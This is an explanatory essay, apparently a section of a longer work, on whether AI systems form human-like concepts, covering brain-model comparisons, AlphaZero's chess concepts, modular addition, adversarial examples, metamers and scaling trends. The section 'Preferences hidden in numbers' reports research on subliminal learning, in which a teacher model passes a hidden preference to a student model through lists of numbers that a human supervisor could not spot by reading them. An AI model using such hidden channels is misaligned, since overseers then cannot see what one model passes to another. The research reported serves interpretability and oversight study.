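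Comparisons between people's brains provide a standard for judging such results. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports that purely geometric transformations can translate one person's visual fMRI representations into another's, because the distances between representations are approximately the same in both people. These transformations resemble the rotations that Cheng and colleagues used to move states between language models. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should count as matching a brain only if it differs from that brain no more than brains differ from one another. Vision models still fall well short of this standard.

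### What a prediction score can hide

A linear map can ignore anything in the model that doesn't help it predict brain activity. Suppose a brain area tracks two quantities, and a network tracks the same two along with 998 others. The map can give the other 998 a weight of zero and predict the brain area perfectly, even though the area has nothing corresponding to most of what the network represents. The map can also magnify a quantity that the network encodes only faintly. A high score therefore means that the network contains the information in a simple form, but not that the network relies on it.

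Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar checked for this by reversing the prediction, trying to predict the networks' units from the neurons. They used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, plus 300 drawings, outlines and other artistic versions, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), an earlier version of the work, reports that good models explain about 50 percent of the variance in macaque IT. Muzellec and Kar's predictions in the reverse direction were much less accurate.

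Muzellec and Kar found no such asymmetry when they compared one monkey's neurons with another's, which makes it less likely that the asymmetry arises only because electrode arrays record few neurons. They also found that the parts of a network that match the brain better predict human behaviour, much as Mahner and colleagues found for universal dimensions.

In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) describes four gaps between networks and brains. He calls this asymmetry the geometry gap, and suggests that networks pick up many brittle features that don't help them generalise. As evidence, he notes that networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images are easier to predict from brains. Another gap, the predictive gap, is the half of the variance in IT that networks fail to explain. It has hardly changed in ten years, and Linsley, Feng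 and Serre (2025) found that as networks become more accurate, their match with primate vision is levelling off or getting worse.

Mineault also thinks that brains strike a different balance between capacity and robustness. In 2019, Stringer and colleagues ranked the independent directions of activity in the primary visual cortex of mice by how much variance each carries. They found that the variance of the Nth direction is roughly proportional to 1/N^α, with α close to 1, so the hundredth direction carries about a hundredth as much as the first. They argued that 1 is a critical value, because the responses would no longer change smoothly with the image if α were lower, and the area could represent less if α were higher. A later study found a similar value in macaques.

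Networks have many private features, yet they also share dimensions with one another and with brains. Mineault's explanation is that methods for finding shared dimensions mostly pick up directions with high variance, whereas networks also have a long tail of directions that each carry very little variance. A small shared core could then coexist with many private features. This is probably part of the answer, but it doesn't fit the results from the 162 networks very well. Their 50 dimensions were chosen to reproduce as much of the similarity table as possible, and the less universal ones still contributed as much as the others, so some of what is specific to a network is not in the tail.

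The shared part may also be less conceptual than it looks. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) attributes networks' match with human vision to texture-like features rather than overall shape. Texture often varies with the kind of object, so if every animal in a set of photographs has fur or feathers, people might label a dimension "animals" when the network is mainly responding to surfaces. In the study of 162 networks, people could say that photographs shared both a meaning and an appearance, but this doesn't show which of the two the network used.

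More demanding experiments can separate models that get similar scores. *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (Kempner Institute, 2026) used leading models to generate images intended to make particular neurons fire at chosen levels, then showed the images to monkeys. The models differed in how well they could control brain activity, even though they had seemed equally good at predicting it. This test is harder to pass by accident because the model has to be right about images that nobody selected in advance.

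AI models also differ from primates in how they process moving images. *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI* (2026) tested this with videos that disrupted objects' appearance but preserved their motion. People and macaque IT handled these videos well, but most networks trained to recognise videos did not. Networks trained to predict what happens next came closest to IT, which is encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis because it concerns summaries that support prediction. But no network reproduced how IT's responses shift over time from depending mostly on appearance to representing motion regardless of what the object looks like.

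Neuroscientists disagree about how much these results explain. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports on an exchange between Mineault and Bing Wen Brunton in *The Journal of Neuroscience* about whether models that predict brain activity will help explain it, and whether an explanation also has to include the body. Teaching a concept doesn't require an exact match between neurons and network units. Much of the unexplained half of IT's activity could concern details that never affect which concept a person applies. Judgments about new cases are more relevant to teaching, and the parts of networks that resemble brains do best on them.

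### Whether the likeness is inherited

A language model learns from text that people wrote. If it groups things as people do, the world may have led both to the same concepts, or the model may have learned ours from the text. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts the first, but most of the evidence is compatible with either. Vision networks have the same problem to a lesser degree, because even those trained without labels learn from photographs of things that people chose to photograph.

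The distinction matters most for an AI that has gone beyond the human data it learned from. Such a system should still form concepts that the structure of the world makes useful, but the concepts it copied from people would be a poor guide to the new ones it develops.

Monkeys provide a little evidence here, because they don't learn from human text. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) compared visual activity in four people and six macaques viewing the same 1,000 captioned photographs. Models trained on images, text or both predicted activity in the two species in markedly similar ways. So when a model trained only on text predicts activity in a person's visual cortex, that doesn't necessarily mean language has shaped that cortex. The model seems to have learned from text some of the structure that macaques get from vision.

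This rules out human culture as the only source of the match, but not human biology. People and macaques inherited similar visual systems from a common ancestor. Language models learn from people's descriptions of what they see, so a match between a model and a macaque could still reflect how primates see.

*Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026) discusses research in which monkeys could apply many rules for sorting pictures, such as animate versus inanimate, to new examples, but failed with rules that depend on human culture. This made their behaviour more like that of networks trained only on images than like that of people. Visible structure seems to be enough for learning some categories but not others. Many of the concepts that people would use to judge a plan, such as consent or ownership, are probably closer to those that depend on culture.

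### Human concepts in self-taught AlphaZero

A cleaner test requires a capable system that learned without human data. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random connections and knowing only the rules, and became far stronger than any person. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) investigated whether human chess concepts had appeared inside the system anyway.

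The researchers defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a chess position. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose programmers had written human chess knowledge into the way it evaluates positions. These concepts included scores for king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers added 116 more specific concepts, such as whether a piece is pinned. They then took positions from 100,000 recorded games and looked for each concept as follows.

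1. They fed the positions to AlphaZero's network and recorded its internal state after each of its 20 blocks of layers, which gave 16,384 numbers per block.
2. For each concept and block, they trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates the concept's value as a weighted sum of those numbers. A penalty on the weights forced the probe to use only a few of them.
3. They tested the probe on 30,000 positions that it had not seen.
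4. They repeated this at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

For concepts with a range of values, they scored the probes by

r² = 1 − (squared errors of the probe) / (squared errors of always guessing the average)

so that 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average. Keeping the probe simple matters because a complicated one could work out the concept for itself. Like the scrambled information in Erik and colleagues' example, the concept might then be present only in a form the network can't use. McGrath and colleagues also ran two controls, probes that used the raw position instead of AlphaZero's internal state, and probes that tried to predict random numbers.

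Probes detected many of the concepts in AlphaZero's network. The probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation had an r² above 0.75 from the tenth block onwards, once AlphaZero had completed 64,000 of its million training steps. The same probe did very poorly early in training, so its later success didn't come from the board position alone. The network also learned to represent whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move. A second AlphaZero, trained from scratch, developed the concepts in much the same way.

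McGrath and colleagues also used human concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. Early in training, the estimate depended mostly on which pieces each side had. King safety and mobility became important much later. This bears on the relevance premise because it connects human concepts to the estimate that guides AlphaZero's choice of moves, not just to information stored in the network.

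Other concepts were missing or hard to find. Probes did badly on several involving pawns, such as the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop. The method may be at fault, because the board usually has many pawns and the penalty stops a probe from using many numbers at once. The r² for Stockfish's score of the balance of pieces fell in the later blocks of the fully trained network, which may mean that AlphaZero evaluates pieces differently from Stockfish.

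In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because a separate search handles them, but AlphaZero's network has to account for some of them itself. The disagreement came from this difference in design, not from AlphaZero evaluating positions in an alien way.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe finds only a correlation, so the network might represent something that usually accompanies a concept instead of the concept itself. They considered changing the network's internal state to see the effect, but warned that this could push it into states it would never normally reach. There is also no set value of r² at which a concept counts as present. The positions came from human games, so the results don't show whether the probes would work in the stranger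 positions that AlphaZero might reach on its own.

AlphaZero came to represent king safety and mobility without seeing any human games. Human players had arrived at the same concepts over centuries because they help to predict who will win. This is what the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts, though chess is a small domain. A sceptic could also object that chess is a human invention, but that objection is weaker than it sounds, because neither concept is in the rules that people chose.

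A more serious limitation is that AlphaZero did not have to work out which basic variables to use. Its input gave the locations of each type of piece separately, so it started with the same variables as a human player. Erik and colleagues' example of two particles shows how much can depend on the choice of variables. A much harder test would be a system that learned from raw scientific measurements, without human labels or a ready-made list of objects.

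Probes for human concepts also can't show how much of what the network has learned falls outside those concepts. Schut and colleagues later found that AlphaZero's games contain features that do not appear in human games.

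## Machine features that people do not share

Networks learn some features that have no obvious counterpart in human thought, and each of these features looks like a counterexample to the convergence premise. How much a feature matters depends on which other learners have it and whether people can learn it. There are three kinds of known cases.

- **Private.** One network has the feature, but other networks trained on the same task may not.
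- **Shared by machines only.** Networks of different designs find the same feature, but people do not.
- **Unfamiliar but explicable.** The feature looks alien until somebody explains it in terms that people already know.

### Adding by rotation

The clearest case of an unfamiliar feature that can still be explained comes from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the days of the week. Four days after Friday is Tuesday. If Sunday is day 0, Friday is day 5 and Tuesday is day 2, so 5 + 4 = 2 with a modulus of 7. A person would add 5 and 4, then subtract 7.

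In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers to do addition with a modulus of 113. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* gives the example 55 + 71 = 13. The main network's training data contained the answers to 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums, but not the rules of addition. The network soon memorised those answers but got most other sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of the others right.

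Nanda and colleagues took the network apart and found that it added by rotating. The same method works for the days of the week.

1. Space the seven days evenly around a circle, so that each step is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. Day 5 becomes a turn of 257.1 degrees, and "four days later" becomes a turn of 205.7 degrees.
2. Combine the two turns. The result is 462.9 degrees, which is a full circle plus 102.9 degrees.
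3. Test each possible answer by turning back that number of steps and taking the cosine of the angle that remains. The cosine is 1 if the turn back ends exactly at the start, and lower otherwise.
4. Repeat this on a faster wheel, where each step is twice as large, and add the two scores. The highest total gives the answer.

| Possible answer | Slow wheel | Fast wheel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday (0) | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
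| Monday (1) | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| Tuesday (2) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Wednesday (3) | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| Thursday (4) | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| Friday (5) | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| Saturday (6) | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second wheel makes the right answer stand out more. This is essential with a modulus of 113, because one step on the slowest wheel is only about 3 degrees, so an answer that is wrong by one scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network used five faster wheels, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answers on either side of it each score about −2.

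The network doesn't measure any angles. It stores the sine and cosine of each turn and combines them using rules from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to the level of guessing. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, its performance improved slightly.

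Someone who has followed these steps can apply them to a new sum, or even a new modulus, so the method is teachable. Some networks solve the same task with a different procedure, called the "Pizza" algorithm. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes it as unfamiliar but interpretable.

These examples are encouraging, but the conditions were unusually good. The researchers already knew the right answer to every sum, and the network was small enough to examine completely. They also knew trigonometry. Someone who had never heard of sines and cosines could have found the same repeating patterns in the network without being able to tell what they were for. The difficulty of teaching people an alien procedure can therefore depend greatly on whether they have the right mathematics.

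### Different solutions to the same task

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended this work to other kinds of arithmetic. In one task, the network received two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and had to identify the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

All the networks they examined used a generalised form of the rotation method. Each network replaced every rearrangement with a matrix (a square table of numbers), chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. More than one set of matrices has this property. In the simplest useful set, each matrix is a single number, which is +1 if the rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Two odd rearrangements combine into an even one, just as −1 × −1 = 1. Knowing only this number narrows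 the answer to 60 possibilities, so the network also needs a set with larger matrices.

Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting points. The networks most often learned the single-number set and one set of 4-by-4 matrices. Some learned a different 4-by-4 set or sets of 5-by-5 matrices, and some learned more sets than others. None learned the 6-by-6 set. Efficiency alone does not explain these choices, because the more common 4-by-4 set performed slightly worse than the other when the total connection strength was the same.

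Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that the networks follow the same principles but differ in the details. These differences are a mild kind of private feature, because mathematicians know every set of matrices that works for this task. Someone who has learned them all can recognise whichever ones a network uses. There is no such list for photographs or language. In the study of 162 vision networks, people could not interpret most of the dimensions found in only a few networks.

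### Preferences hidden in numbers

A stranger example of a private feature involves two language models, a teacher and a student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure.

1. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers.
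3. They train the student on the remaining replies.
4. They ask the student what its favourite animal is.

The student often names cats, although it has seen only numbers. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They found that it largely depended on the teacher and student starting as copies of the same model.

Later experiments support this but show that the dependence is not absolute. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student then named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. The other student, from the Llama family, named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

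*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied what the teacher and student models had in common, using small Pythia language models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students developed a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any student in a control group. Among those students, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different random starting points and had seen their original training data in a different order, the share was 19 percent and the median increase was 0.8 percentage points.

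*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which changes what it writes about animals and, slightly, which numbers it picks. Training the student, a copy of the same model, to pick the same numbers shifts its activity in the same direction, so it also comes to prefer cats. When the researchers blocked the shift while the teacher was writing its numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference.

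A preference for cats would affect another model's choice of numbers differently. When Blank and colleagues shifted the model OLMo in its own direction for a trait, it became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen produced with the same trait. If this explanation is right, subliminal learning is only weak evidence against shared concepts. Both models may have a concept of cats, with the accidental connection between that concept and certain numbers being specific to each model. A person could learn nothing about the world from that connection, because cats have nothing to do with those numbers.

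It still matters to someone who supervises what one AI passes to another, because they could not find the preference by reading the numbers, though they might notice something odd by counting them. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher started a list with each number. These kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect in the Pythia models and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models, so more of the signal in OLMo models must lie in how the numbers are arranged.

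The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained one student that mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers, but in only 13 percent when they left out the standard opening instructions it had seen in training. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's connections instead of training only a small added set, as most experiments do. Tang and colleagues later produced the effect in a small model while adjusting all of its connections, so it doesn't always depend on training only an added set.

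### Patterns in photographs that people cannot see

Features that only machines share are the most serious challenge to the convergence premise, and the best evidence for them comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. The change to a photograph can be too small for people to notice, and an alteration designed to fool one network often fools others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that these errors, which many researchers had regarded as a malfunction, often occur because the networks are responding to patterns that do help to identify what is in a photograph.

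They define a feature as any rule f that gives each image x a number. Suppose the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0

and it is robust if it remains useful after the most damaging small change δ to each image:

average of [lowest value of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

For example, pointed ears might average 0.7, which falls to 0.6 after the most damaging change. A faint pattern of pixels might average 0.5 and fall to −0.3. Both features help identify cats in ordinary photographs, but the pattern is not robust, because a tiny change can make it indicate a dog.

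Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such patterns are real by training a network on images that looked mislabelled.

1. They took a photograph of, say, a dog and chose another label at random, such as "cat".
2. They altered the photograph very slightly until an existing network classified it as a cat. To a person it still showed a dog.
3. They labelled the altered photograph "cat" and did the same with the rest of the training set.
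4. They trained a new network on these images alone, then tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new network classified 63.3 percent of ordinary photographs correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, compared with 95.3 percent for a network trained normally. On a simplified version of the larger ImageNet collection, the figures were 87.9 and 96.6 percent. If the alterations had only exploited a fault in the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful about real cats.

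In a harder version, the new label depended on the original one, so that every dog was labeled a cat, for instance. The features people could see in the images therefore consistently matched the wrong label. The new network still got 43.7 percent right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 percent on the ImageNet photographs.

Networks of different designs also learn many of the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the images from the harder version, which they had made using a network called ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for ResNet-50.

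Separately trained networks can therefore learn the same patterns from the data without those patterns being ones that people use. The patterns are predictive, but people looking at the same photographs do not notice them. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on such patterns, no explanation of it can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people.

Some adversarial examples do not depend on patterns like these. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from the examples that do. The bugs are private features because they exploit blind spots in one network's particular connections. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged from the start that such examples exist. Their percentages come from image classifiers of 2019 and may not carry over to today's large models.

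A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could reply that these patterns are not natural abstractions, because natural abstractions are supposed to survive noise and a tiny amount of carefully chosen noise wipes these patterns out. This reply may save the hypothesis, but it does little to help a supervisor if an AI bases its decisions on such patterns. The supervisor would still lack the relevant concepts, whether or not the patterns count as natural abstractions.

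### Noise that a network takes for a cat

Adversarial examples look the same to people but different to a network. Researchers can also make model metamers, which are images that a network treats as the same but that look completely different to people. The name comes from research on human vision, where metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical, such as pure yellow light and a mixture of red and green.

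In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made model metamers by recording a network's activity at one layer while it processed a natural image. They then adjusted random noise until it produced almost the same activity at that layer. From that layer on, the network's responses to the two images were nearly the same, and it gave both the same label.

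People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They did well with metamers from early layers, which closely resemble the originals, but little better than guessing with those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. All ten standard vision networks in the main experiments showed this pattern, including some trained on larger collections of images. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did two speech recognition networks, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise to listeners.

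Some of these vision networks ranked among the best at predicting activity in the visual system. Across models, Feather and colleagues found no reliable connection between how well a network predicted brain activity and how well people recognised its metamers. A network can therefore predict brain activity well and still classify an image as a cat when people see only noise.

Most metamers reflect features specific to one network rather than features that machines share and people lack. Like people, other networks usually couldn't recognise the late-layer metamers of a standard network, and those they did recognise were mostly ones that people recognised too. Each network seems to ignore differences that matter to people and to other networks.

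Individual people might have metamers of their own, in which case having them would be a normal property of systems that recognise things. Nobody can check this directly, because making metamers requires complete access to the system's internal activity. Feather and colleagues doubt that people have them, because some changes to a network's design or training greatly reduced the problem.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* that the late-layer metamers of single networks remain unrecognisable. They then matched each metamer to several networks at once, which should cancel out the quirks of any one of them. But metamers matched to groups of convolutional networks, an older design for vision, were recognisable even at late layers. Other networks classified about 42 percent of late-layer metamers correctly,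 compared with under 20 percent in most earlier experiments.

The same method did not work well with transformers. Metamers matched to four standard transformers were neither natural-looking nor easy to recognise. If each transformer's quirks were unique to it, combining the transformers should have helped more, so they may share some quirks that other designs lack. That would be worrying, since most large models are now transformers. This evidence is weak, however, because the method may suit transformers less well, and because Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with other networks instead of testing people.

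Metamers may also exaggerate how strange networks are. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched in a different way for images that change as much as possible without changing a network's response. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these images far better than they recognised metamers. So even if a network treats some images of noise as cats, those images may not be typical of what it treats as a cat.

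### Whether the mismatch would last

Networks may learn features that people do not share because their training is too narrow. A classifier is trained only to give the right labels, so it may rely on a faint pattern of pixels instead of ears if both predict the label. Broader training might make such patterns less useful. The results on metamers are evidence against this, because networks trained without labels or on more images still produced metamers that people could not recognise. However, these networks only processed separate images or sounds, and none had to act in the world.

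A more direct remedy is adversarial training, in which a network is repeatedly trained on altered images to give their original labels. Ilyas and colleagues used a network trained this way to make a new version of their photographs that contained mainly robust features. An ordinary network trained on this version was accurate on normal photographs and also much harder to fool. In Feather and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise, both for people and for other networks, so it seems to remove many private features.

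But the late-layer metamers were still less recognisable than natural images. Among networks that had all had adversarial training, the most robust did not reliably have the most recognisable metamers. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that networks trained without the fragile patterns were harder to fool but worse at classifying natural images. A developer who wants the best performance therefore has a reason to leave those patterns in, and some of a superhuman system's advantage could depend on them.

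People may also be able to learn about a feature they can't perceive. Biologists can't see ultraviolet light, but they can photograph the ultraviolet markings on a flower and learn which insects the markings attract. Similarly, a filter could amplify a faint pattern in photographs until people could see it, and a person who used the filter to classify new images correctly would have a usable concept of the pattern. This works only if the pattern has a fairly short description. If the pattern is a weighted sum over thousands of pixels, the person can read the filter's output but can't hold the concept in mind.

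People may also be able to partly see some of these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* discusses experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. They did well above chance on most of the images. Choosing from labels the experimenters offered is much easier than noticing a pattern unprompted, but the results suggest that people can learn something about how networks classify images.

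### Tangled representations

Standard training may also produce concepts in a form that is hard for people to learn, even when the network behaves perfectly. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point and outputs its colour. Each unit inside the network also has a value at every point, so researchers can view everything the unit does as a picture.

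Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that produce the same image of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a project that evolved images over many generations without a fixed goal. The second learned to copy the finished skull by standard training. The evolved network built the image from orderly parts, while the trained one had what they call a fractured entangled representation.

"Fractured" means the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces. For example, it might use one mechanism to add numbers in calculus and another to add them in physics. "Entangled" means things that should be independent affect each other, so changing the hair colour in a portrait also changes the leaves in the background. When the researchers varied individual connections, the evolved network was much better at changing one meaningful aspect of the picture at a time.

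*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem as a difference between observing and intervening. Two networks can agree on every observed input and still respond differently when someone changes one part of the process, so comparing their predictions on those inputs would not reveal the difference.

If large models have such representations, matching their features to human concepts will be harder than the theory of natural latents suggests. There might be no single feature for a person to learn, only fragments that each apply in some circumstances. But the evidence comes from networks that each generate one image, and Kumar and colleagues present their claim about large models as a hypothesis. They also don't think standard methods must produce tangled representations.

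Standard training methods can produce a tidy general procedure, as they did in the modular addition networks. According to Barez and colleagues, the procedure grew gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, which were removed later. Nanda and colleagues found that this did not happen without some form of regularisation, such as a penalty on large connection strengths. Training can apparently clean up a messy solution if there is pressure to do so and a simple rule to learn.

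Networks trained on modular addition also had plenty of examples of a single exact rule. Kumar and colleagues expect tangled representations to do the most harm where examples are scarce, particularly at the edges of human knowledge. Many of the concepts people would most like to learn from a superhuman system are probably at those edges, and a person might have to learn them as a long list of special cases.

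## Whether convergence continues beyond human ability

Most of the evidence on convergence comes from systems that are no better than people at the task, such as vision networks that sorted photographs of everyday objects and language models that recalled capital cities. As systems improve, their likeness to people could keep rising, or it could peak near human level and then fall. Studies of weaker systems would find the same upward trend in both cases. AlphaZero is the main exception. It had far surpassed human chess players, and researchers still found concepts such as king safety inside it.

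### Olah's conjectured curve

In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) describes a curve Olah drew of how easily people can interpret models as the models get stronger, including a conjecture about what happens past human level. Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Hubinger warns that the account is his own interpretation of what Olah believes.

1. Very simple models are easy to interpret. In linear regression, for example, each input has a single coefficient that shows its effect.
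2. Somewhat stronger models are much harder. They lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that don't quite track the real thing.
3. With more capacity, the concepts become crisper and closer to human ones, and interpretation gets easier until about human level.
4. Beyond that, the concepts are still crisp but increasingly alien, and interpretation gets harder again.

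Olah had some evidence for the third stage, since he found the vision network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the earlier, weaker AlexNet. The fourth stage was a guess. Presumably a system that already has the best human concepts can only improve further by finding others.

Strong AIs might go on converging with one another while moving away from people. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* expects something like this. He thinks a system needs a different ontology to make much smaller prediction errors than people do, and that any ontology that accurate would be very different from ours. If so, similarity scores between AI models would keep rising, but this would not reassure a human supervisor.

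Hubinger suspects that the curve falls at the end only because it assumes an unaided human. A person with AI assistants might find strong models just as easy to interpret, or easier. That could help the person check an AI's plans, but they could learn the AI's concepts only if the assistants managed to teach them.

### Object recognition

The closest large-scale evidence is about how much networks resemble people and monkeys, which is related to how easy the networks are to interpret but isn't the same thing. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared this resemblance with networks' accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs. Networks with higher accuracy were better at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys' IT cortex, up to an accuracy of about 70 percent. Above that, the predictions got worse as accuracy rose.

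The same reversal appeared in a second set of recordings, from monkeys looking at different parts of a picture. This comparison is unusually relevant because 111 of the networks were as accurate as humans and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), matched activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) only as well as MobileNetV3 (2019).

Linsley and colleagues also had people mark the parts of each photograph that helped them recognise the object, and compared these with the parts that most affected each network's decision. The closest match came from an adversarially trained network, which captured about half of the variance in people's choices, while more accurate networks matched people much less closely.

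These results resemble Olah's curve, although the peak seems to come before human level. But the accurate networks had started to use clues such as backgrounds and watermarks, and someone who learned that a network relies on a watermark could use the same clue within minutes. A network can therefore become less like people without becoming harder for them to understand. Linsley and colleagues call many of the new strategies inscrutable, which would be closer to what Olah had in mind, but their examples are easy to explain.

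Training networks to rely on the parts of photographs that people had marked also reversed some of the change. These networks made more human-like decisions and predicted IT better. The drift away from people may therefore come more from what training rewards than from ability itself.

Other researchers find that the match with brains levels off and does not fall. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions. They fitted curves to two scores, each scaled so that 1 is the highest possible:

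match with neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

match with behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10^13 operations. The behavioural score measures whether networks confuse the same objects as primates do. On these curves, more computation would eventually make the behavioural match perfect but leave the match with neurons at 0.48.

The behavioural curve is more relevant to teaching, and it is encouraging, but its exponent is so small that halving the remaining gap in behaviour would take 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000, times as much computation. The perfect score is an extrapolation far beyond the networks in the study, and the task was ordinary object recognition, so the result gives little information about systems that see things people miss.

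The later and larger *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, November 2026) used eight sets of brain recordings from macaques and people. The match between networks and brains rose with the amount of training and then levelled off in every type of recording. Different network designs ended up at similar levels. A network modelled on the brain's feedback connections matched much better after little training, but with more training transformers caught up and could overtake it.

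Among accurate networks, Linsley and colleagues found that the match to brains declined as accuracy rose, whereas Gokce and colleagues found that it still improved slightly. Their methods may explain part of the difference. Linsley and colleagues drew their trend lines through the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy, while Gokce and colleagues fitted a type of curve that can level off but can't rise and then fall. A plateau seems the safer conclusion, because it appears in eight datasets and is enough to contradict the idea that better networks keep becoming more brain-like.

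Some of the plateau comes from the measurements. Scores rose steadily when Gokce and colleagues used more pictures to fit the map from network to brain, and this helped more than anything else they tried. Training the networks partly on brain data helped only a little. It raised one transformer's average score from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy at recognising objects fell from 78.3 to 76.9 percent. This small trade-off is consistent with the idea that the best features for the task are no longer the most humanlike ones.

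### Reading times

Predicting the next word of a text is one of the few tasks on which ordinary AI models have probably passed people, and researchers can compare the two directly. Readers slow down at unexpected words. A model's surprisal at a word is

surprisal = −log₂ (probability the model gave the word)

so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. If the model's expectations resemble a reader's, its surprisal should help predict how long the reader looks at each word.

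In early studies, language models that were better at predicting words were also better at predicting how long people took to read them, but this relationship later reversed. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) tested five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models on two sets of reading times. Within each family, the models that predicted words better predicted reading times worse. The larger models' predictions underestimated how long people took to read names. Oh and Schuler suspected that these models had memorised sequences of words from their training text.

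More training can also worsen a model's fit to human reading times. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) describes research on the Pythia models, which were trained on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their fit peaked after about 2 billion tokens and then declined.

Here, models clearly become less human-like as they improve, but there are several explanations, and most have little to do with alien concepts.

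One explanation is that large models know more about rare words. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) found that the decline in fit to human reading times was steepest for the least frequent words, which larger models predict too accurately. Suppose an article about scaly mammals is about to mention a pangolin. A small model might give "pangolin" a probability of 1/4,096, or 12 bits of surprisal, while a large one gives it 1/16, or 4 bits. A reader who hasn't thought about pangolins for years still slows down. The large model has better information, but its concept of a pangolin could be the same as the reader's.

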